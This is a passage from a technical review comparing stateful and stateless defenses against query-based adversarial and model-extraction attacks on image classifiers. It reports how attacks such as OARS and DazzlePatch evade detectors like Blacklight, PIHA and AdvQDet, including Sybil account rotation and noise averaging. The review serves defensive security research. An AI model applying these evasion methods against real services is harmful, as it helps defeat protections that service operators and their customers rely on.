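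The spy must already have the picture, or something very close to it, and a rejection does not show who sent the earlier copy. The leak still matters when few people could have the picture. For example, an employer could check whether anyone had uploaded a confidential diagram since the last reset, and might guess who did it.

A per-account defense avoids this leak, but Sybil accounts defeat it. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this as a strong tension between security and privacy. They suggest a service could reject a query only after a random number of similar ones, so that a single rejection would reveal less about any one customer. They did not test this, and it would give attackers more answers. Returning a stored answer to exact repeats would not solve the problem either, because the spy could change the picture slightly before sending it.

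The same rule lets one customer block another's pictures. Anyone can use one query to send a widely shared photograph just after a reset, and the service will then refuse it to everyone else until the next reset. This follows from how Blacklight works, but Debenedetti and colleagues tested only whether rejections reveal other people's queries. Lee and colleagues warn of a related risk, that an attacker could overwhelm a similarity detector with harmless near-duplicates. They made sequences of these by adding random noise to a picture, and Blacklight's default version flagged 97 of 100 sequences on CIFAR-10 and 76 of 100 on ImageNet. Investigators who relied on these flags would waste time on harmless queries.

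The fingerprints reveal much less than the images do. Someone who stole them would need the secret salts to check whether a particular image was among those fingerprinted. Even reversing all 50 hashes of a CIFAR-10 image would reveal at most 1,000 of its 3,072 colour values, and only the broad range each falls in.

### PIHA, a more tolerant fingerprint

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) proposed a similar defense that uses a perceptual hash. Pusan National University, where the researchers developed it, says this hash stays the same under small changes to the image and its colours.

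According to Feng and colleagues, PIHA starts computing the hash by smoothing the image, which removes fine detail and much of the faint noise that attacks add. It then converts the colours to a format that separates brightness from hue, and divides the image into blocks. Within each block, it uses local binary patterns, a method that compares each pixel with its neighbours and records which are brighter. Making the whole image slightly lighter changes every pixel value but few of these comparisons.

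This gives PIHA an advantage when an attacker changes the colours or brightness of each query, since such changes can move many values into different bands and prevent a match in Blacklight. But PIHA may also match different pictures that look alike, as dhash did with video frames. Its false positive rate could be much lower than dhash's because it uses a different hash, but a service would need to measure that rate on its own customers' pictures before relying on PIHA.

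## How attackers adapt to content matching, and the repairs proposed

Blacklight and PIHA compare queries regardless of sender, so changing accounts does not help an attacker against them. But the attacker can see which queries the service rejects. In 2023, Feng and colleagues used this information to defeat both defenses without knowing which one they faced.

### Learning from rejections

An attacker can estimate how far apart queries must be by seeing which ones the service answers and which it rejects as too close to earlier ones. The attacker can then space queries just far enough apart to be answered, since closer queries give better information about the model.

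Feng and colleagues call this approach Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling, or OARS, and added it to six existing attacks. Keeping Blacklight's salts secret does not prevent OARS, because the attacker needs only the results of the similarity test, which the service's replies reveal.

Query blinding, the older way of disguising queries, does not adapt to the defense's responses. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, it succeeded at most 1% of the time with five of the six attacks. With the sixth, Square, it succeeded on 33% of images, after two queries on average.

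The table shows how often the OARS version of each attack succeeded on 100 images, with the average number of queries per success in brackets. NES, HSJA and QEBA had to produce a chosen label, while the other attacks could produce any wrong label.

| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 83% (1,646) | 92% (8,578) |
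| Square | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 99% (191) | 87% (203) |
| HSJA | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 76% (2,811) | 91% (29,998) |
| QEBA | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 95% (1,384) | 96% (22,947) |
| SurFree | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 67% (155) | 100% (1,892) |
| Boundary | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 90% (915) | 46% (1,278) |

Without OARS, all six attacks failed every time against Blacklight. With OARS, the best attack succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on ImageNet. A repeat on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave similar success rates, from 83% to 99%.

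Blacklight still made some attacks much harder. HSJA and QEBA, which had to make the model output a chosen label without seeing its scores, succeeded on only half of the ImageNet images and needed about 28,000 to 38,000 queries. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can avoid most of this difficulty by using SurFree.

The added cost was small. NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 against one protected by Blacklight, a difference of less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest increase Feng and colleagues estimated was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet.

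These tests used classifiers on the researchers' own computers. Wu (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacked commercial cloud services and found that query-based attacks work less well there than research papers suggest. The success rates in the table may therefore be too high for a real service, but they can still be compared fairly with Blacklight's original results, which also came from laboratory models.

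### Stricter settings and combined defenses

A service could respond by treating less similar images as matches. Blacklight's threshold is the share of hashes that may differ between two matching images. Raising it from the default of 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the number of shared hashes needed for a match from 26 to 16 out of 50. Feng and colleagues found that this change raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images. All six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because they spread their queries further apart in response.

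Changing the hashes did not help much either. The researchers tried four other combinations of window length and band width, adjusting the threshold each time to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%. Every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with a common perceptual hash, NES succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against Facebook's PDQ.

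When Blacklight and PIHA were run together on CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time without any modification. The pair behaves like a single defense with a somewhat stricter rule, and attackers adapt to it in the same way. Combining the two also exposes honest customers to the false positives of both.

Another option is to hide matches by returning a random label or noisy scores instead of a rejection. Feng and colleagues expect that an attacker could often recognise such answers from their distribution. Random labels can also let someone cause a misclassification without altering a picture, because sending the same picture twice may return a wrong label the second time.

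The weakness extends to text. An adapted version of TextFooler, one of the attacks that Blacklight had stopped, succeeded 78% of the time. However, it changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader could easily notice.

### When a wrong guess costs an account

OARS is cheap because the attacker loses only one query per rejection, which costs about 0.15 cents. If the service closed the account instead, the attacker would lose an account with each wrong guess about the similarity test.

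In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed one OARS attack in detail, a version of NES that defeated Blacklight on an ImageNet picture after 3,075 queries. Blacklight rejected about 80 of the queries (2.6%). At $1.50 per thousand, the queries would cost about $4.60. If each rejection had also closed an account, the attacker would have needed about 80 accounts, adding $8 at $0.10 each or $800 at $10 each.

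To avoid banning honest customers over chance matches, a service could wait for eight matches in about 300 queries. At Blacklight's false positive rate of 0.37%, an honest customer would average only about one match in that many queries, but the attacker would need just ten accounts. Customers with fixed cameras would still risk being banned.

A per-account defense that bans accounts, such as Stateful Detection, makes it expensive for an attacker to learn from its reactions. Feng and colleagues therefore did not use OARS against it. Running the ordinary attacks from a few accounts was cheaper, because the defense could not link the accounts. Combining bans with a global store would prevent this, since a query from a new account would still match those from the old one. Feng and colleagues did not test that combination. Attackers would again have a reason to pay for accounts, so the strength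 of the defense would depend on the price of an account.

Account records alone are not enough. The malware defense IIoT-SDA keeps a separate history for each account but only rejects queries, and five of the six OARS attacks succeeded against it at least 97% of the time.

### A mathematical limit on detection

The attacks succeed by moving queries just outside the range in which the defense finds matches. A service that widens this range to catch those queries also gets more false positives. Hooda and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off.

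In their model, an attacker adds random noise δ to an ordinary image. Each of the image's d colour values changes by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation β. The defense converts images to features with a function H and flags two images if their features lie within τ of each other. The researchers assume that H roughly preserves distances:

K_L‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U‖x₁ − x₂‖.

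Here K_L and K_U are positive constants. The left-hand inequality implies that the defense can detect the altered image only if the noise has length at most τ/K_L, so the detection rate α_det is at most the probability that the noise is that short.

The right-hand inequality limits how large τ can be. Any two unrelated images closer than τ/K_U will match. If M is the average distance between unrelated images, Markov's inequality says that at most a fraction K_U·M/τ of pairs lie farther apart than that. The false positive rate α_fp is then at least 1 − K_U·M/τ, which rearranges to

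τ ≤ K_U·M / (1 − α_fp).

Putting the two results together gives

α_det ≤ P[‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp)].

The length of this kind of noise follows a known distribution, so the right-hand side equals

γ(d/2, r²/2) / Γ(d/2), where r = (K_U/K_L) · (M/β) / (1 − α_fp).

Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial, and γ is the part of its defining integral from zero to r²/2. Lowering the false positive rate or increasing β lowers this upper limit on detection.

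The upper bound on detection is too high to limit today's defenses. In thousands of dimensions, the noise nearly always has a length close to β√d, so the formula allows almost perfect detection until the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated photographs. The attack queries that Li and colleagues measured were far closer together than two such photographs. The formula also defines a false positive as a match between one pair of images, but a global store compares each query with perhaps millions of others.

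The assumption about distances does not strictly hold for Blacklight or PIHA, which can give two slightly different images the same hash. The researchers' experiments with both defenses are better evidence for the trade-off.

Those experiments also showed that when the attacker used larger random changes to spread queries out, the estimated directions were less effective at pushing the model towards an error. In Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, however, this loss of effectiveness and the need to probe the defense together added only about 600 queries to the NES attack.

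### Following a chain of related queries

OARS hides the similarity between any two queries, but the attacker still has to send many queries about the same picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) to detect those queries as a group.

QPA represents past queries as points in a graph. When a query arrives, QPA computes its PIHA hashes and finds the earlier query that shares the largest proportion of them. If this proportion is high enough, QPA links the two queries, using the proportion as the link's weight. An attack produces a growing tree, with clusters of test images around each version of the picture. Most ordinary queries stay unconnected.

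The suspicion score of a connected group G is the sum of its link weights:

PAS(G) = Σ w(e), for all links e in G.

A sum works better here than an average. Two tourists' nearly identical photographs might have a link with weight 0.95, for a total score of 0.95. An attacker might reduce the weight of every link to 0.3, but 300 queries would still have a total score of about 90.

QPA then applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the highest score is an outlier:

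G = (Y_max − Ȳ) / s.

Y_max is the highest score, Ȳ is the mean of all the scores and s is their standard deviation. If G exceeds a critical value and the group has at least 15 queries, a small neural network examines the group's shape to distinguish the regular trees of an attack from the looser groups that honest queries form by chance. Removing this network raised the average false positive rate from 0% to 5.3% in tests with HSJA.

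OARS attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time on average against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The highest rate against QPA was 20%, for Square on CIFAR-10, because Square sometimes finds an adversarial example within ten queries. QPA rejected 0.23% of frames from YouTube videos, while Blacklight rejected 31.68%. Blacklight's designers had measured a rejection rate of 1.74% on their own YouTube frames, so results for video depend heavily on which frames a test includes.

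QPA took an average of about 20 queries to detect an ordinary attack, and it clears its records every 24 hours. An attacker could therefore send about 20 queries a day without being detected. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that such an attack would take 333 days, dividing an average attack length of 6,721 queries by 20.2. But a few attacks that need far more queries than the rest raise that average. SurFree needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and QPA took 45 to detect it. At 45 queries a day, the attack would take about four days.

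### Comparing the changes between queries

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a defense called GWAD that examines how each query differs from the one before. Let δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ be the change from one query to the next. GWAD computes the cosine of the angle between successive changes:

DS = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖ ‖δᵢ‖).

This number ranges from −1, when the second change goes in exactly the opposite direction to the first, to 1, when both go in the same direction. Many attacks give it characteristic values. Suppose an attacker tests a picture x by sending x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is random noise. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors have nearly equal lengths and are almost at right angles. If each has length L, the product of the two changes is about −L², and each change has length √2·L. The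 result is

DS ≈ −L² / (2L²) = −0.5.

HSJA produces many values near −0.5 because it uses 96% of its queries to estimate directions in this way. NES, which follows each random change with its opposite, produces values near −0.71. Values for unrelated photographs are much more scattered.

GWAD makes a histogram of the last 256 values and uses a neural network to check whether it resembles an attack. It detected at least 99.4% of query sequences from each of six attacks, including when trained on one image collection and tested on another. Moving queries further apart does not necessarily hide the pattern, because the angles can stay the same when the steps get longer. Park and colleagues tested GWAD against two kinds of adaptive attack and found it significantly more robust than earlier stateful defenses.

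However, the network learns the patterns of particular attacks. An attack that searches differently may leave a pattern that it does not recognise.

### Looking for a trend in the scores

The defense Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 checks the model's scores for the drift that an attacker's search causes. The service can run this check even if it shows customers only labels, because it still has the scores.

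The defense first collects similar queries into sequences. It hashes segments of each image much as Blacklight does, but with wider bands, so more distant images match. It also rounds some values up at random, which makes its reactions less informative to an attacker. Looser matching lets more harmless queries into the sequences, and the score check is meant to remove them.

Once a sequence has at least 15 queries, the defense lists the model's scores for whichever label it gave the first image. It applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures how strongly each score relates to those before it:

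Q = n(n + 2) Σ r_k² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h.

Here n is the number of scores, and r_k is the correlation between scores k queries apart, for k up to a chosen maximum h. A large Q is unlikely if the scores are unrelated to their order, so the defense flags the sequence when the probability of a Q that large is below 2.5%.

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones, which included camera stills. In a larger mixture of ImageNet traffic, an average of 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless, compared with 42% for Blacklight. A slow change in a real scene, such as fading daylight, could still resemble an attack.

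There is limited evidence that the defense works against adaptive attackers. Lee and colleagues ran OARS versions of HSJA and the Boundary attack against the similarity stage alone, on 20 images from each collection, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But neither succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in the same test either, although Feng and colleagues had achieved success rates of 82% and 98% there, so the attacks in the newer test were apparently much weaker. Lee and colleagues also did not test an attacker who tries to hide the drift in the scores.

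Similarity matching can fail even when an attacker does little probing. Scattered changes to single pixels can alter enough of Blacklight's hashes to prevent a match between images that look almost the same. A Boundary attack modified to exploit this evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings. The new defense uses random rounding partly to make such evasion harder.

### A test of the newer defenses

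QPA, GWAD and another defense, AdvQDet, all performed well in their designers' tests. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, published by Ali, Azad and colleagues in June 2026, retested all three and found ways to evade each one.

GWAD failed against the ordinary Square attack, which was not among the six attacks it was trained to recognise. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Square succeeded 63.8% of the time when it could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.05, it succeeded over 99% of the time, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of its queries. GWAD probably missed the attack because Square changes blocks of pixels instead of adding random noise to the entire image.

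QPA's results depended on how the test limited changes to the image. QPA's designers had limited the total change Square could make, and under that kind of limit Square succeeded only 1% of the time in the new test. When Ali and colleagues instead limited the change to each pixel to 0.05, Square succeeded 32.5% of the time, although QPA flagged 98% of its queries. A version of Square that changed more blocks at once succeeded 59.5% of the time.

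AdvQDet was harder to evade. It compares queries using a version of CLIP, a neural network that describes the content of pictures, that was further trained to recognise altered copies. It usually detects an attack by the third query. When it finds a match, it returns the answer it gave for the most similar earlier picture instead of rejecting the query. The OARS version of Square never succeeded against it.

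The researchers developed the DazzlePatch attack to get past AdvQDet. It searches for changes to the centre of the picture and surrounds it with a different photograph in each query, so that the queries look less alike. The finished adversarial example has its original border. The attacker can also repeat the search from a new random start, for example each time the service clears its store.

Ali and colleagues then added random cropping, which keeps only a random part of each query and enlarges that part. This often removes some of the borrowed border, making the queries easier to match. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet pictures on which DazzlePatch had succeeded after each number of runs.

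| Runs completed | Largest change per pixel | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

Cropping reduced the attack's success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points. At the original limit of 0.05 on changes to the picture, it reduced success after ten runs from 39% to 21.5%. The last two rows also allow larger changes, so the rise from 39% to 75.5% does not come from persistence alone.

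The researchers tried once to adapt the attack to cropping, by raising the limit from 700 to 5,000 queries and adjusting the attack. This increased success in a single run from 11% to 17%. Cropping meant the attack needed considerably more queries, but the researchers did not test an attack designed specifically to overcome it.

If the service clears its store once a day and the attacker makes one run after each reset, 22 runs take about three weeks. The attacks that Li and colleagues paused at every rejection needed about three years against Blacklight. DazzlePatch is faster because it gets hundreds of answers in each run. AdvQDet missed about a third of DazzlePatch's queries, even with cropping.

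AdvQDet also produces many false matches among pictures that naturally look alike. In a collection of German traffic signs, it wrongly matched 90.7% of 30 km/h speed limit signs with signs of other kinds. A stricter threshold reduced this to 31.8%, but 72.6% of 80 km/h signs still produced false matches. Because AdvQDet returns a stored answer when it finds a match, an honest customer could receive, without warning, the label for a different sign.

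### Which of the newer defenses still need accounts

QPA links queries by content alone, without using accounts. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can switch between accounts at negligible cost. When four attacks ran at once in traffic that was 99% harmless, QPA flagged 97% of the attack queries if the attacks targeted the same picture and 94% if they targeted different ones.

The score check by Lee and colleagues also builds its sequences from content, so 15 similar queries from 15 accounts can form one sequence. The service needs account information only afterwards, if it decides to ban those responsible. AdvQDet likewise compares pictures without using the sender's identity.

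QPA and the score check act only after about 15 related queries rather than after a single match, so they reveal less than Blacklight about what other customers have sent. However, an attacker still gets answers to those first queries, and some attacks need few answers beyond those.

GWAD is different because it compares consecutive queries. On a busy service, other customers' queries would fall between the attacker's and disrupt the pattern, so the service would first have to separate the traffic by account, address or some other identifier. An attacker could then rotate identities, as they can against Stateful Detection. Filling GWAD's histogram of 256 values takes 258 queries, and the SurFree attack can finish in fewer than that from a single account. Ali and colleagues tested GWAD with a histogram that was already full when the attack began, and it still failed to stop the Square attack.

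## Defenses that keep no record of queries

A stateless defense treats each query separately, so an attacker gains nothing against it by dividing queries among accounts. The service has no stored queries to clear, and a rejection can't reveal what another customer has sent. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason to avoid storing queries: an attacker who leaves long gaps between queries forces a stateful defense to keep and search a very long history.

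A service that keeps no record of queries can't recognise an attacker's search by spotting near-duplicate queries. It can instead make every answer less useful for searching, or block inputs that ordinary customers are unlikely to send.

### Adding noise to every input

Random Noise Defense adds faint random noise to each image before the model classifies it. The noise rarely changes the label, so most customers don't notice it. It affects attackers more because they measure tiny differences between answers. An attacker who wants the slope of the gap L between the top two scores now gets

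[L(x + μu + νv₁) − L(x + νv₂)] / μ.

Here μu is the attacker's small change to the image x. The service adds νv₁ to one query and νv₂ to the other, where v₁ and v₂ are random and ν sets the strength of the noise. If ν is much larger than μ, most of the difference the attacker measures comes from this noise. Qin and colleagues found that the protection depends on the ratio ν/μ.

The attacker can reduce this ratio by making larger changes. When μ and ν were both 0.01 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger changes make the attacker's estimate of the slope less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The service therefore benefits from adding more noise than the attacker can match, but the noise also makes the model less accurate.

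With ν at 0.02, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10, nearly doubling the model's mistakes, and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. Further training on noisy images allowed the researchers to raise ν to 0.05, with accuracies of 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet.

The defense gave modest protection against Square, the best attack. Qin and colleagues let attackers adjust the size of their changes and repeat queries to average out the noise. With ν at 0.02, Square still succeeded on about 88% of CIFAR-10 images and 90% of ImageNet images. The stronger noise and extra training reduced these rates to 62% and 85%. Some other attacks failed more than half the time, but an attacker can use Square instead of them.

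### Averaging the noise away

Suppose each answer contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If the attacker sends the same image n times and averages the answers, the error shrinks to

σ / √n.

An attacker who averages the answers to repeated queries needs n = (σ/t)² queries to reduce the remaining error to a target t, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With a target of 0.001, noise of 0.01 requires 100 queries and noise of 0.1 requires 10,000. A service that cuts its noise to a tenth to protect accuracy therefore lets the attacker reach the same target with a hundredth of the queries.

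Real attacks often need less precision than this. A gradient estimate already averages over many random directions, and a random search can recover from a few wrong steps. In Qin and colleagues' tests, each attack had 10,000 queries per image. Sending each query ten times cut Square's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. The same repetition slightly increased NES's failure rate on ImageNet, from 76.2% to 78.1%, probably because it left fewer queries for the search.

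Averaging gives the attacker the mean score over many noisy versions of the image, which is a blurred form of the model's original scores rather than an exact copy. Qin and colleagues derived a limit on the attacker's error that stays above zero however many times the attacker repeats each query, and concluded that averaging gives the attacker only limited help. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that this is an upper limit on the error, so it guarantees that the attack does at least this well. A defender needs a lower limit, which would guarantee that the attack does no better.

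### Why extra queries are a weak barrier

An attack that normally takes 150 queries would take 15,000 if the attacker repeated each one 100 times. At $1.50 per thousand, the cost would rise from about 23 cents to $22.50.

Limiting each account to 1,000 queries a day would stretch the attack to 15 days for an attacker with one account. But an attacker with 15 accounts could finish in one day, and at ten cents each the accounts would add only $1.50 to the cost. Rotating accounts doesn't weaken the noise, but it gets around the limits that would slow the averaging.

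A stateless service also can't detect that many accounts have sent the same picture, which a global store of queries would detect easily. Noise and stored queries can reinforce each other, because noise forces the attacker to send more of the queries that a store detects best.

### When the attacker sees only labels

Random errors in the labels a model returns can badly disrupt an attack that doesn't account for them. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) showed this in *PopSkipJump* with a classifier of handwritten digits. When they randomly changed one label in 20, the HSJA attack needed changes to the image nearly four times as large. Sending each query three times and taking the majority label almost restored the original result.

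Their own attack, PopSkipJump, copes with noise more cheaply. It estimates how unreliable the labels are near the decision boundary, then calculates how many queries it needs for a good estimate of the direction. If each answer is wrong with probability ε and the boundary is otherwise sharp, their formula implies that this number grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2ε)².

The factor is only 1.23 when 5% of answers are wrong, and it rises to 4 when 25% are wrong. A service that mislabelled one in 20 of its honest users' queries would therefore increase this part of the attacker's work by about 23%. PopSkipJump did not need to change the images more at a 5% error rate than it did without errors.

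Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested classifiers that add noise to inputs, crop them at random or switch off random parts of the network. Against these classifiers, PopSkipJump found adversarial examples about as close to the original images as those HSJA found against classifiers without these defenses. Heavy noise could still increase the number of queries PopSkipJump needed, up to a million in some attacks. Random cropping, which made AdvQDet harder to evade, thus did little by itself except increase the number of queries an attack needed.

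### Rescaling the scores at random

A service can avoid the loss of accuracy by disturbing only the scores. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) propose this in *Random Logit Scaling*. A classifier first computes a number called a logit for each label, then converts the logits into probabilities. The defense multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number m, which it draws afresh for each query. For any two labels i and j, the new probabilities satisfy

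p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)ᵐ.

The defense keeps the same label in first place, so accuracy doesn't change, but the gap between scores that guides the attacker varies erratically. For example, if the original probabilities are 80% "cat", 15% "dog" and 5% "fox", "cat" still scores highest, but its lead over the other labels varies.

| Factor m | Cat | Dog | Fox | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
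| 0.5 | 59.4% | 25.7% | 14.9% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0.93 |

An attacker who sends the same picture twice could see the gap move from 0.34 to 0.93, far more than a small change to the picture would move it.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Square's success rate was 100% without a defense, 60% with factors between 0.5 and 10, and 43% with factors between 0.5 and 1,000. Input noise with ν = 0.02 reduced the success rate only to 79% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

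The Square attack could then take up to 1,000 steps and average several of the model's answers at each one. The table shows its success rate on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Defense | 1 answer per step | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

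Averaging works slowly against the widest range of factors because large factors push the top score to almost 100%, whatever the original score was, and fewer than one answer in 100 has a factor below 10. But in a separate test with 25 answers per step, the Square attack succeeded 62% of the time against the narrow range and 76% against the wide one. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that repeating queries enough times can remove the randomness, but point out that it also makes an attack easier to detect.

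An attacker who sees precise scores might get reliable information from a single answer, which may work better against this defense than averaging. The same factor multiplies every logit, so it cancels out in the ratio of the differences between three labels' logits. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test this attack.

Honest customers get less reliable scores. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy rose from 2.7 percentage points to 4.0 with the narrow range and 4.5 with the wide one. A hospital that asks a doctor to check every uncertain scan could miss some, because the service might report high confidence in them.

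Random Logit Scaling also does nothing against an attacker who uses only the predicted labels. The best label-only attacks in Liu and colleagues' tests needed fewer than 200 queries on average. Dashtbani and colleagues considered this weakness a small problem because they expected such attacks to need thousands. A service whose customers don't need scores could withhold them, which would hide more from attackers than scaling does.

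### Misleading scores without randomness

An attacker can't average away a distortion that is the same every time, but may be able to learn how it works. An earlier defense, AAA, adjusts the scores so that progress towards an error often looks like a setback. Fu, Guo and Luo countered it by reversing the search whenever it got stuck. Against one version of AAA on ImageNet, this reduced the accuracy of the model under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues found a similar weakness on CIFAR-10, where reversing the search raised the Square attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

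Fu and colleagues' Dashed Line Defense divides the possible gaps between the top two scores into many narrow bands. In half of them, the reported gap shrinks as the true gap shrinks, and in the other half it grows. The attacker doesn't know which kind of band the current image is in, so it can't reliably tell from the reported gap whether the true gap is shrinking. On one ImageNet model, accuracy under the ordinary Square attack was 72.3% with this defense and 1.6% without it.

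The most successful attack on the defense, which sometimes accepted an apparently worse image to escape a dead end, reduced accuracy to 60.9%. But the same attack reduced accuracy only to 58.1% on a model with no defense, so it was weak to begin with. A better-designed attack might reduce the defended model's accuracy much further.

Javeri and colleagues use the model's gradient to choose their misleading scores. They ran two adapted versions of Square against a large ImageNet model: one that averages, meant for random defenses, and one that reverses direction, meant for AAA. The better of the two succeeded 30.1% of the time against their defense, 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% against AAA. Neither version was designed for the new defense, so the comparison doesn't show how it would fare against an attack that was. The new defense also moves scores further from the model's true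 scores, on average, than the other two do. All three defenses leave the label unchanged, so they don't protect against label-only attacks.

### Blocking unlikely inputs

Some model extraction attacks use computer-generated images that look nothing like a customer's photographs. A service can look for such images by checking each one individually. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, June 2026) presents a defense of this kind for systems that detect intruders in the computer networks of power grids. These systems often return only "attack" or "harmless", so they have no scores for a defense to alter.

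FlowGuard uses a density model, which estimates how likely an input is among legitimate data. A neural network f learns to turn random noise into realistic data by moving it gradually from time 0 to time 1. To score a query x, FlowGuard runs this motion backwards until it reaches a starting point z₀, and computes

log p₁(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt.

The first term measures how typical z₀ is of the random noise, which follows a bell curve. The integral corrects for how much the motion spreads out or squeezes nearby points. FlowGuard blocks the query if the result is below a threshold that the researchers set using legitimate data.

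FlowGuard was tested on CIFAR-10 images, not network traffic. In an example with ten queries, five ordinary images scored between 8,479 and 16,886, while five from the MAZE extraction attack scored between −1,504 and −1,349. MAZE uses no real images. It trains a generator to produce images on which the target model and the attacker's copy disagree, and this training does not reward images for looking natural.

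The main test used 200 attack queries, from either one client or 100 clients, and 200 ordinary images. The researchers repeated it with DisGUIDE, a second generator-based attack. They compared FlowGuard with PRADA, which examines the distances between one client's queries, and FDINet, which checks the model's internal features for distortions. The table shows detection coverage and false positive rates.

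| Defense | MAZE, 1 client | MAZE, 100 clients | DisGUIDE, 1 client | DisGUIDE, 100 clients | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| PRADA | 84.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 53% |

### Two queries per client

PRADA was bound to fail in this experiment because dividing 200 queries among 100 clients leaves each client with two queries and only one distance between them, far too few for PRADA's statistical test. Dividing the queries could hardly have changed FlowGuard's result, because FlowGuard gives an image the same score regardless of who sends it.

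PRADA is a more serious obstacle to MAZE than the drop to zero suggests, because a full attack would give it far more queries to analyze. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), who introduced the attack in *MAZE*, gave it a default budget of 30 million queries, which is 300,000 per client when divided among 100 clients. To keep every client to 100 queries, too few for PRADA's original design to test, an attacker would need 300,000 accounts, which would cost $30,000 at ten cents each.

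FlowGuard could be an even greater obstacle. If it blocked 96.5% of queries throughout the attack, getting 30 million answers would take about 857 million queries and cost roughly $1.3 million. But a sample of 200 can't establish that rate for an attack whose generator keeps changing as it learns. An attacker could also train the generator to produce images that score well on a similar density model. Schwarzer and colleagues say an adaptive attacker might narrow the difference in scores, but they did not test one. They used one image dataset and one target model, and ran each test once.

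The false positive rate is a more immediate problem. FlowGuard blocked 34 of the 200 ordinary images, or 17%, which is about 46 times Blacklight's rate of 0.37% on ordinary photographs. Attacks made up 85% of the MAZE queries and ordinary images it blocked, because half the queries in the test were attacks. If attacks were 1% of the traffic, they would make up only about 5% of blocked queries. An honest customer couldn't get past the block by sending the picture again, since it would get the same low score.

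### Attackers with real data

An attacker can avoid unnatural images by using real ones. KnockoffNets, an older extraction attack, sends pictures from an existing collection to the target and trains a copy on the outputs. Kariyappa and colleagues report that, with suitable pictures, the copy reached up to 97% of the target's accuracy. Because these pictures are ordinary photographs, a density model trained on photographs is unlikely to give them low scores. Schwarzer and colleagues limit their claims to attacks that use no real data.

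Density models can also give high scores to data unlike their training data. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on CIFAR-10 rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10's own images. FlowGuard blocks only inputs with low scores, so it would let such photographs through.

The filter is more useful where realistic data are hard to get. When attackers used handwritten digits to copy a model that classifies clothing, the copy reached only 41% of the target's accuracy. Traffic records from a power company's network are much scarcer than photographs, so FlowGuard may suit its intended use better than the CIFAR-10 test suggests.

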